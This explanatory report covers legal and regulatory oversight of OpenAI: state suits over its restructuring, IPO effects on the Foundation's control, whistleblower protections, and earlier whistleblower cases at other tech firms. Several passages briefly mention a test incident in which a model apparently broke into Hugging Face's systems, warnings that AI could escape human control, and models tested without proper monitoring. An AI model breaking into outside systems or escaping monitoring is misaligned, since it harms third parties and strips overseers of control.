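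Bonta also sued the Foundation, although an attorney general in a charity case normally protects the charity's assets from people who misuse them. He treats the charity and its company as a single business and seeks penalties from both. Anything the Foundation had to pay would come out of money meant for the public. He may have included the Foundation because it controls the PBC, so that a court order would bind the committee as well as the company.

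In the complaint, Bonta quotes unnamed "current and former employees of OpenAI" as warning of "a meaningful risk" that AI could escape human control "in the very near term". California was now using insiders' words against OpenAI in court, a year after a settlement announcement that left out the former employees' letters. It used them to show that the case was urgent, not to prove any particular violation.

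### Other investigations

Most other state actions concern ChatGPT's users. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of 42 states. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that the subpoena covered advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. OpenAI said it took the concerns "seriously" and would cooperate.

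Florida sued OpenAI and Altman that month, alleging that they put speed and profit ahead of users' safety and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Boone reports that by November at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT users. These states cannot enforce the settlement, but their cases may produce evidence about one of its terms, OpenAI's promise to California and Delaware to keep reducing risks to teenagers. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "partially compliant". If Florida proved that these protections did not work, Bonta and Jennings would have a stronger argument that OpenAI had broken its promise.

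After the Hugging Face incident, fifteen other attorneys general sent Altman a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records, stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in until it could run such tests safely, and ensure that no employee suffered for whistleblowing. All fifteen were Republicans, while Bonta and Jennings are Democrats, so the pressure on OpenAI comes from both parties. The attorneys general would have to go to court to enforce their demands.

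The coalition reports that on October 14 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards. The demands are part of a wider investigation of AI companies under consumer protection law, which does not cover the Foundation's oversight of the PBC.

### What a public offering would change

Not For Private Gain cites a report that OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. An initial public offering would not in itself end the Foundation's control, because investors would buy ordinary shares and the Foundation would keep its Class N stock. Some public companies already have similar arrangements, such as Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through shares with extra votes.

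OpenAI's bankers might argue that investors would pay more if the Foundation had less power. The Foundation could agree to weaken the Class N stock after notifying the attorneys general, and most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the offering.

New shares would make it slightly easier for stockholders other than the Foundation to dismiss a director. If each share carries one vote, they would have needed the votes of about 90% of their own shares at closing and about 86% after the March 2026 funding round. They would need about 83% if OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, and about 81% if the Foundation also sold $25 billion of its stock, at the March price, to pay for its planned grants. These thresholds are still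 very high, especially since many small investors in listed companies do not vote.

The share price is probably a bigger threat to the Foundation's independence. If the committee halted a major release and OpenAI's shares fell by 5%, the Foundation's stake would lose about $9.5 billion at the March valuation. The PBC's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' losses, including the Foundation's, in a safety decision. But a fall in the share price would be public within minutes, while the harm prevented by the delay might never be visible.

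Aguilar and Bracy, two leaders of the coalition, want investors to know about these conflicts before they buy. They write that no charity with 501(c)(3) status, the standard US tax category for charities, has taken a company it controls public before. That may be true of the tax category, but Blue Cross of California and the Hershey trust both controlled listed companies. But neither charity's mission depended on its company being willing to hold back a profitable product.

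State officials have raised the same issue out of concern for state pension funds. In May 2026, ten attorneys general led by Montana's Austin Knudsen asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely because of Altman's outside investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). They argued that the pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, since many funds hold whatever is in a stock index.

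A public offering could also reveal some of what the settlement left secret. A company that sells shares to the public must normally file its charter, bylaws and most important contracts with the SEC. If it first files confidentially, it must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The contract that gives the committee its approval right may well be important enough to require filing, although OpenAI could ask to black out parts of it.

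## What insiders risk and what protects them

Bonta and Jennings can see much more of OpenAI than the public can, but they may still need an employee to tell them where to look. That employee would risk a job, and possibly stock worth millions of dollars, in an industry with few large employers. A researcher on an H-1B work visa who lost the job would usually also have to find a new sponsor within 60 days. Former employees have less to lose, though many still hold the company's stock and have promised to keep its secrets.

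Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Whistleblower laws limit this by forbidding retaliation against people who report specified kinds of wrongdoing to specified recipients. Most of these laws cover reports of illegal conduct, and a few cover serious dangers to the public. A change to a company's mission may not fall into either category, so an employee who sincerely believes that a restructuring is a disaster for humanity could have no protection for telling a regulator so.

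### One letter under four laws

Suppose a charity controls an AI company in San Francisco. An engineer there learns of a plan to transfer some of the charity's shares to investors, and writes to California's attorney general that the transfer would violate the charity's charter. The company finds out and fires the engineer. A colleague who left the company a year earlier sends a similar letter.

The engineer's best hope is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, as amended by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023). It bars employers from retaliating against an employee for giving a government agency information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. A charter is neither, so the engineer's protection depends heavily on how they describe the problem. If they write only that the transfer betrays the mission, the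 letter could look like a complaint about policy. They would be much safer writing that the directors were about to give away charitable assets in breach of their duties under state law.

The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), draws the same line, stating that the law does not protect an employee who discloses policies that seem "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like". But the engineer does not have to name the law at issue, and motive does not matter. It is less clear how a court would treat a disclosure about a transfer that has not happened yet, since the statute refers to information that discloses a violation. The statute also protects the engineer for refusing to work on the transfer, but only if the transfer would actually be illegal. A reasonable but mistaken belief that it is illegal would not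 be enough.

The instructions also cite an appeals court decision that reporting publicly known facts does not count as a disclosure. That would be a problem for a current employee who wrote a letter like *Not For Private Gain*, which cites court filings and press reports in its footnotes. The decision may carry less weight now, because *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide for employees and employers, cites a 2023 ruling by the state's supreme court that a report can qualify even if the recipient already knew the information.

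If the letter qualifies, the engineer has to show only that it contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. If an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can rebut it. An engineer who wins could get the job back, along with lost pay, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000. But if the company proves that it had an independent reason, the engineer gets nothing. Borkenheim, in *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, reports a ruling that such an employee does not count as the winning party. An employer that finds a breach of its data policy while investigating a whistleblower has a promising defense.

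Attachments could also put the engineer at risk. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company might treat its financial forecasts or model designs as trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act offers limited protection. It gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official, including a state official, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it would not cover disclosure in an open letter.

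The former colleague is in a weaker position. Section 1102.5 protects employees, and a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was their employer. It forbids a new employer from punishing someone for a report made in an earlier job, but it probably does not stop the old company from retaliating against someone who first reported after leaving, for example by shutting them out of a stock sale. The engineer is also a former employee, but has up to three years to sue over the dismissal.

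Protection under federal securities law depends on who receives the report. In 2018, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so the engineer's letter to an attorney general would not count. A complaint to the SEC before the dismissal could have protected the engineer, if the engineer reasonably believed that the company had misled investors about who would control it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects reports to supervisors, Congress and federal agencies, but not to state attorneys general, and it mainly applies to companies with publicly traded securities. The former colleague can send the SEC a tip and may receive 10% to 30% of what it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. Rule 21F-17 would bar the company from using an exit agreement to prevent the tip.

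The whistleblower chapter of SB 53, California's AI safety law, covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An engineer who maintains a chatbot's payment system would not qualify. Covered employees must also reasonably believe that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Moving shares to investors might make such an incident more likely by weakening the people who could stop a release, but a court would probably find the connection too remote. The chapter does not mention former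 employees. It protects reports to "the Attorney General", meaning California's, so it would not cover the same letter sent to Jennings.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing the group of employees who qualify for protection. That criticism is fair, but the law also helps employees outside the group. A large developer that ignores its own published safety framework now violates a state statute, and any employee can report that under section 1102.5. If the company promised in its framework that the charity's safety committee would review new models, then stopped the reviews after the share transfer, the engineer could report a violation of law instead of a betrayal of the mission.

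The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive gives former employees the strongest protection. It expressly covers people who learned the information through a job they have since left, and they cannot sign this protection away. It also allows them to disclose trade secrets when necessary to reveal a breach. However, it covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, data protection and financial services, and people must normally report to their employer or to an authority designated by the EU or a member country. A letter to California about American charity law is therefore not covered, because neither its subject nor its recipient qualifies. Since August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, so an employee in OpenAI's Dublin office could report a false safety assessment to the European Commission's AI Office.

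| Law | Engineer who still works at the company | Colleague who has left |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Protected if the letter reasonably alleges a violation of law, not just of the mission | Probably unprotected against the old company; a new employer may not punish reports made in an earlier job |
| SEC rules | Unprotected unless the engineer also reports a possible securities violation to the SEC | May send the SEC a tip, and no exit agreement may prevent it |
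| California SB 53 | Unprotected unless the engineer works on safety risks and reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Not mentioned |
| EU whistleblower directive | Unprotected, because the letter concerns US law and goes to a US official | Unprotected for the same reasons, though the directive does cover former employees |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The ten former employees who wrote to Bonta and Jennings in April 2025 probably had little protection under any of these laws. They could write fairly safely because OpenAI had given up its strongest means of keeping them quiet a year earlier.

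OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that gave them a share of its profits. Employees earned these units over several years and would normally keep the earned, or "vested," units after leaving. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing employees could lose even their vested units unless they signed a release within 60 days. The release contained a lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI and barred them from revealing that promise.

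Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed both the open letter and the court brief, refused to sign the agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Employees who signed could not tell the public why they had gone quiet, so outsiders might easily have assumed they were satisfied.

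Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known its documents allowed it to. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that allowed OpenAI to cancel units. Altman may not have read every clause he signed, but as chief executive he was responsible for what the company threatened its staff with. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units and released them from promises not to criticize the company, except where the promise was mutual. Markov's declaration in the Musk case concerns this episode.

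OpenAI still had some power over its former staff because its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so former employees could sell theirs mainly through sales the company organized. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had promised to treat current and former employees alike in those sales. A stock-market listing would remove most of this power, because former employees could then sell to anyone.

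Press coverage, not a court ruling, ended the exit agreements, and current law would prevent only part of a similar arrangement. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from reporting violations to the government. SB 53 extends this to contracts, but only for employees who work on safety risks. Neither forbids a company from paying a departing researcher to promise not to criticize it publicly. Seventeen former employees took part in the April 2025 appeals, and far fewer might have done so if OpenAI could still have canceled their stock.

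### "Right to Warn" and the complaint to the SEC

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

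They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away earned pay in retaliation for it;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

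The last of these is the most contentious, because employees could decide for themselves that the other channels had failed and then publish information that the company had a legitimate reason to protect. The signatories asked for it only until an adequate anonymous channel existed. OpenAI agreed that debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. That October it published its policy on raising concerns.

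In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on a complaint to the SEC by lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers. The lawyers said OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They said the agreements also banned criticism of the company, with no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the agency to fine OpenAI, review all its agreements and have it tell current and former employees that they were free to report violations. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit process.

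The SEC is not known to have taken any action against OpenAI over the complaint, although it did pursue similar allegations against other companies. In September 2024, it announced settlements with seven listed companies, which paid more than $3 million in total over agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards. The SEC may have decided that OpenAI had already fixed the problem, or it may have investigated and found too little evidence. SEC investigations are normally confidential, so the lack of public action does not show that OpenAI's agreements were lawful.

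### The dismissals of October 2026

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say publicly what each of them had done.

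The insiders' accounts differ because they were apparently accused of different things. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR" was his job. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that the company was writing its policies for such an investigation as it went along.

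Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow a model's written reasoning and spot dangerous plans. According to the letter, he kept managers informed, discussed the work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

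Wang's case mainly concerns her access to an executive's email, not outside contacts. She had been given the access for recruiting, and the letter says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and they point out that the resulting article damaged their own work.

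Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Many people in AI safety use disappearing messages as an ordinary precaution, but the setting also deletes evidence that could have shown whether the researchers shared secrets. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

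Outsiders cannot tell who is right without OpenAI's written policies from that summer and the findings of its investigation. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if the company said which rule each researcher broke, as far as their privacy allows. The researchers' explanation of the motive is weaker than their account of events, because they know what they did and what OpenAI told them, but not everything that the people who fired them considered.

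Even if every disputed fact were resolved in the researchers' favor, the law might not protect them. As safety staff they were probably "covered employees" under SB 53, but neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects conversations with METR or Redwood. Both laws protect reports to public authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem. Balesni's discussions with executives might qualify if they included a specific danger or violation, but general advice about how the industry should keep models monitorable probably would not.

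The letter came after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them. A current employee who wrote a similar letter could not be sure of protection under SB 53. The law protects a report to "a person with authority over the covered employee" or to another covered employee who can investigate. Neither description clearly fits Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee but does not work for the company.

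In the letter, the researchers showed more concern for their former colleagues than for getting their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to go ahead with its plan to bring in outside safety auditors, to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI met the first request at least formally in November, when it announced that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company. The announcement is some evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end those partnerships.

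### The earlier warnings and the letter from Congress

On October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked for a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

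The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, it is more serious for OpenAI than the dispute over the dismissals, because employees had identified a weakness that might have been fixed in time. It would also help Bonta, who has to show in his lawsuit that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate.

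Executives did not act on what the two employees said, a problem that a ban on retaliation does not solve. SB 53 partly addresses it by requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to whoever reported a problem and, at least once a quarter, share reports with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. A warning sent through this channel should therefore reach the board, though perhaps not for three months, which might have been too late in this case.

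In August, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress had already written to OpenAI and Anthropic about security. Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had answered fully. In the October letter, the lawmakers added that OpenAI's August 31 reply did not mention the two employees' warnings, and they set a November 13 deadline for answers to 11 sets of questions. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly. Twenty members of the minority party cannot issue a subpoena on their own, though they can embarrass a company.

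Outsiders can't easily tell how many employees of AI companies know about the official channels or trust them. Reportedly, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, so many were willing to put their names to a view about how the industry should develop AI. But signing a petition alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own manager. Better evidence should come from California, where, starting on January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports. Very few reports could mean that little is wrong or that employees are afraid, so the summary would be most useful alongside an anonymous survey of staff.

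### Why companies want confidentiality

OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust". AI companies have secrets worth keeping. A competitor who learned how a model was trained could save months of work, and a criminal who learned how a company monitors its agents could try to avoid detection. Safety researchers often know the most about both. If each researcher could decide alone what to share with friends at other organizations, a company would soon stop telling them much, and its safety work would suffer.

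Confidentiality can also make outside oversight easier. A company is more likely to let METR inspect its systems if it expects both its own staff and METR's to follow agreed rules. One careless message could cause executives to limit access for every evaluator. A company that dismisses someone may also be unable to defend itself fully in public without revealing the secret it was trying to protect or private details about the employee.

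Lawmakers have accepted much of this argument. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law. The attorney general must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing the reports to other officials. The "Right to Warn" signatories also accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when they speak in public.

A company's need for secrecy justifies restrictions on sharing technical details more than restrictions on expressing opinions. OpenAI did not need a lifelong ban on criticism to protect its code, because its staff had separately promised to keep such information confidential. Secrecy also doesn't justify stopping an employee from privately telling an attorney general that a charity is about to lose control of its assets, since the attorney general can already demand the relevant documents.

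A company has to make its rules clear before it punishes people for breaking them, even when the rules are justified. Even if the three researchers broke OpenAI's rules, their complaint that staff could no longer tell what was allowed deserves an answer. A vague rule does the most harm to cautious employees, who will avoid conversations that the company would have allowed.

### Bills in Congress

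The proposed federal remedy is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced with bipartisan support on May 15, 2025. The Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. A matching House bill went to the Committee on Education and Workforce the same day. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) listed no vote on the House bill as of January 2026. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the same month, includes a section on retaliation. None of these proposals is known to have become law.

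Grassley's bill would bar companies from retaliating against someone for reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if the company had broken no law. This would fill the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, point out that federal law has long applied this standard to government employees. They consider it broader than SB 53's, since a danger can be substantial without threatening 50 people. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

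Retaliation would remain difficult to prove even under a better law. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of retaliation, but the public facts do not establish that. A better law could put more of the burden of proof on the company, as California's already does, but a court would still have to decide whose explanation to believe.

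The bill would do less for people who object to a change of governance. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the bill could leave out employees who report violations of state AI law, as well as evaluators who test models under contract. The same gap would probably exclude reports of violations of state charity law, on which the insiders based their appeals to Bonta and Jennings. The engineer in the example might argue that moving control to investors endangered public safety, but that danger would depend on what future directors did, so it would hardly be specific.

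A whistleblower law can cover former employees, as New York's expressly has since 2022. Protecting reports about a company's mission is harder, because almost any business decision could conflict with someone's reading of a mission as broad as OpenAI's. Bonta and Jennings could have avoided that problem in their settlement by forbidding OpenAI to retaliate against anyone, including a former employee, who told them about a possible breach of the settlement. None of the 20 commitments that Not For Private Gain lists includes such a ban.

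## What earlier whistleblowing at technology firms achieved

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of law, and regulators can act on such reports most easily. In six well-known cases at technology companies, action came fastest when an insider told an agency that a company was breaking a rule the agency enforced. The table shows where each case stood in late 2026. The second column contains allegations, and the fifth notes any official finding.

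| Case | Allegation | Evidence supplied | Who received it | Official response | What happened to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos employees, 2014–2015 | Blood tests were unreliable and the company misused quality checks | First-hand accounts of laboratory work, with some emails and data | State and federal health regulators | Finding of "immediate jeopardy" to patients about four months after the main complaint | Company lawyers threatened two of them; one later testified against the founder |
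| Frances Haugen, Facebook, 2021 | Facebook knew it was harming teenagers and misled investors and the public | Thousands of internal documents | SEC; five state attorneys general | No announced SEC case; the states investigated within months and settled after almost five years, with no admission of wrongdoing | Had already left; became a campaigner |
| Peiter Zatko, Twitter, 2022 | Weak security breached a 2011 FTC order | A detailed complaint with internal documents | SEC, FTC, Justice Department | FTC inquiry; no public finding on the claims after four years | Twitter had already fired him; he later took government jobs |
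| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | An image generator too easily made violent and sexual pictures | His own test results | FTC, after US senators | FTC confirmed receipt; no announced action | Still worked at Microsoft when he wrote |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams, Meta, 2025 | Facebook helped Chinese officials with censorship and misled Congress | Internal documents and her own account | SEC, Justice Department, Senate | Senate hearing; no announced enforcement | An arbitrator barred her from promoting her memoir |
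| Attaullah Baig, Meta, 2025 | Weak security at WhatsApp breached an FTC order | His SEC tip is not public | SEC | No announced action on security; a judge dismissed his retaliation suit but let him try again | Meta fired him |

### Theranos and the laboratory inspectors

Theranos was a Silicon Valley startup that said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw its devices give unreliable results. Shultz complained to New York's health department in 2014 under a false name. In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. By December, federal regulators were investigating complaints from two former employees, according to Weiss's *Health Regulators Are Investigating Theranos's Blood Test Technology*.

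CMS inspectors finished their visit to the company's California laboratory on November 20. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety" and gave it ten days to respond, Fortune (2016) reported. CMS's later sanctions letter listed five basic conditions the laboratory had failed to meet, including those for blood-cell testing, testing equipment and methods, and the laboratory's director. That July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory for two years.

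These findings were narrower than the insiders' allegations. Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no finding on several accusations, including that the company cheated on proficiency tests, which check a laboratory's results against known samples. The lack of a finding did not clear the company, and the inspectors had found many other problems. Theranos's devices often failed the company's own accuracy requirements, according to press accounts collected in KFF Health News' *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*.

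Inspectors might have come without Cheung's complaint, since CMS described the visit as partly a routine recertification, but they probably learned from it where to look. They could then compare the laboratory's records with written standards, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive patients. Theranos also could not legally test patients' blood without a certificate, so CMS could harm the company's business without first winning a lawsuit.

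The criminal case took far longer. Cheung testified at Holmes's trial, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, whom Cheung and Shultz had been most worried about. By then, Shultz's family had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

### Haugen's documents and the states' case against Meta

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in May 2021 with thousands of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them that September, including one about research that linked Instagram to worse body image among some teenage girls. Her lawyers filed eight complaints with the SEC, according to Just Security. Fortune (2021) reported that some of the documents also went to the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Vermont.

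Haugen's lawyers chose the SEC partly because it protects whistleblowers, but they had to argue that Facebook had misled its investors, although most of the harm she described was to users. Chicago Policy Review's *When Even the SEC Can't Police Bad Behavior* argues that Facebook had already warned investors of such risks and that securities law gives users no standing. Lawyers quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook Whistleblower's Claims Test SEC's Reach* were more hopeful, because Facebook had paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for not disclosing that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data. Haugen's lawyers filed two more complaints in February 2022, about misinformation on climate change and covid-19, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Social Science Research Council.

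The SEC has not announced a case over any of these complaints, but Meta, Facebook's parent company, disclosed in a 2026 quarterly report that a judge had allowed parts of a shareholder suit over the same matters to proceed.

The state attorneys general had laws better suited to the evidence. On November 18, 2021, about two months after the first stories, they announced a nationwide investigation of Instagram, citing reports of Meta's internal research (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram's Impact on Young People*, 2021). Eight states led it, including all five that had received Haugen's documents. Herbert Slatery, then Tennessee's attorney general, said that Instagram was harming young people and that "Meta's own documents show that" (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation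 Into Instagram's Impact on Young People*, 2021). Meta called the accusations "false" (quoted in Fox 5 DC, *State attorneys general investigating Instagram's effects on children, young adults*).

When the states sued Meta in 2023, they turned Haugen's broad complaint that the company put profit ahead of children into specific claims that a jury could decide. They alleged that Meta had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, which a federal law forbids, and that it had misled the public about safety, which state consumer laws forbid.

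The jury never decided them, because Meta settled on August 26, 2026, eight days after the trial began. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the terms include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 that only a parent can lift, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. The settlement needed a court's approval. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the full $17.1 billion only if other platforms agree to similar terms. The guaranteed $12.19 billion works out to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

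Meta did not admit wrongdoing, News From The States reported, so the settlement is not an official finding that Haugen was right. A New Mexico jury did find against Meta in March 2026 and ordered it to pay a $375 million civil penalty. But the state had run its own undercover investigation with decoy accounts, so Haugen's documents contributed less to that verdict.

Former Meta employees helped the multistate case by providing documents and testifying. The legal news service MLex summed up its conclusion in the title of Hughes (2026), *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*. Shortly before the trial, Meta asked a federal judge to bar one whistleblower from testifying. The judge refused and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*. *Meta reaches $17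 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had also signed the April 2025 letter about OpenAI, told the jury that Meta consistently put profits over safety. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had refused to admit the former OpenAI employees' brief, presided over the Meta trial, where lawyers could cross-examine the insiders.

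Haugen was only partly responsible for the result. In May 2021, before any of her documents appeared, Bonta and 43 other attorneys general had urged Facebook to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Her documents then gave them evidence of what the company knew. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says her disclosures also contributed to the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission had already proposed that law in December 2020, but her disclosures may have affected the final text.

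Her disclosures may also have made later ones harder. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, says later whistleblowers have alleged that Meta responded by having lawyers supervise sensitive research so that it could claim legal privilege over the results. If so, later insiders at Meta would have fewer documents to copy.

### Twitter, WhatsApp and existing FTC orders

An existing order should make a regulator's job easier, since the company has already promised to behave in a certain way. Twitter had been under an FTC order since 2011. According to Senator Markey's office, hackers had taken control of Twitter's systems when almost every employee had administrative access to them, and the company settled with the FTC by agreeing to run a proper security program and stop misleading users.

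Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", was Twitter's head of security from 2020 until it fired him in January 2022. That July he filed complaints with the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order. Twitter replied that outside audits showed it had complied, and that Zatko had not worked on those audits and did not fully understand its obligations, according to KTVZ's *How much trouble is Twitter in with regulators?* Zatko had written in his complaint that he learned of the failure to comply from his own staff, who knew the problems well. His lawyer stood by the complaint.

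BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the FTC opened an inquiry after Zatko's complaint, but the agency has not published a finding on his allegations. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the FTC turned its attention to the company's conduct under his ownership. In February 2024 the FTC (2024) wrote to Congress about whether outsiders had gained access to users' private information and about the mass departure of Twitter employees. FTC staff concluded that Twitter's security employees had kept journalists invited by Musk from getting direct access to the company's systems. This conclusion did not address whether the previous management had broken the 2011 order.

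The inquiry also became a partisan fight. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Biden-Harris FTC Chair Lina Khan 'Weaponized' Agency Against Elon Musk* (2024), House Republicans accused the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, of using the agency against Musk. In May 2026 the company, by then called X Corp., asked the FTC to end a stricter 2022 version of the order. It argued that the order applied to a company that "no longer exists", according to the summary in the FTC's request for public comments (2026). Senator Markey's office (2026) replied that X was Twitter's successor and that Musk "knew what he was buying". In July, four years after Zatko's complaint, the FTC was still preparing its decision, according to Swift's *US FTC fields ideologically charged comments for X privacy petition* (2026).

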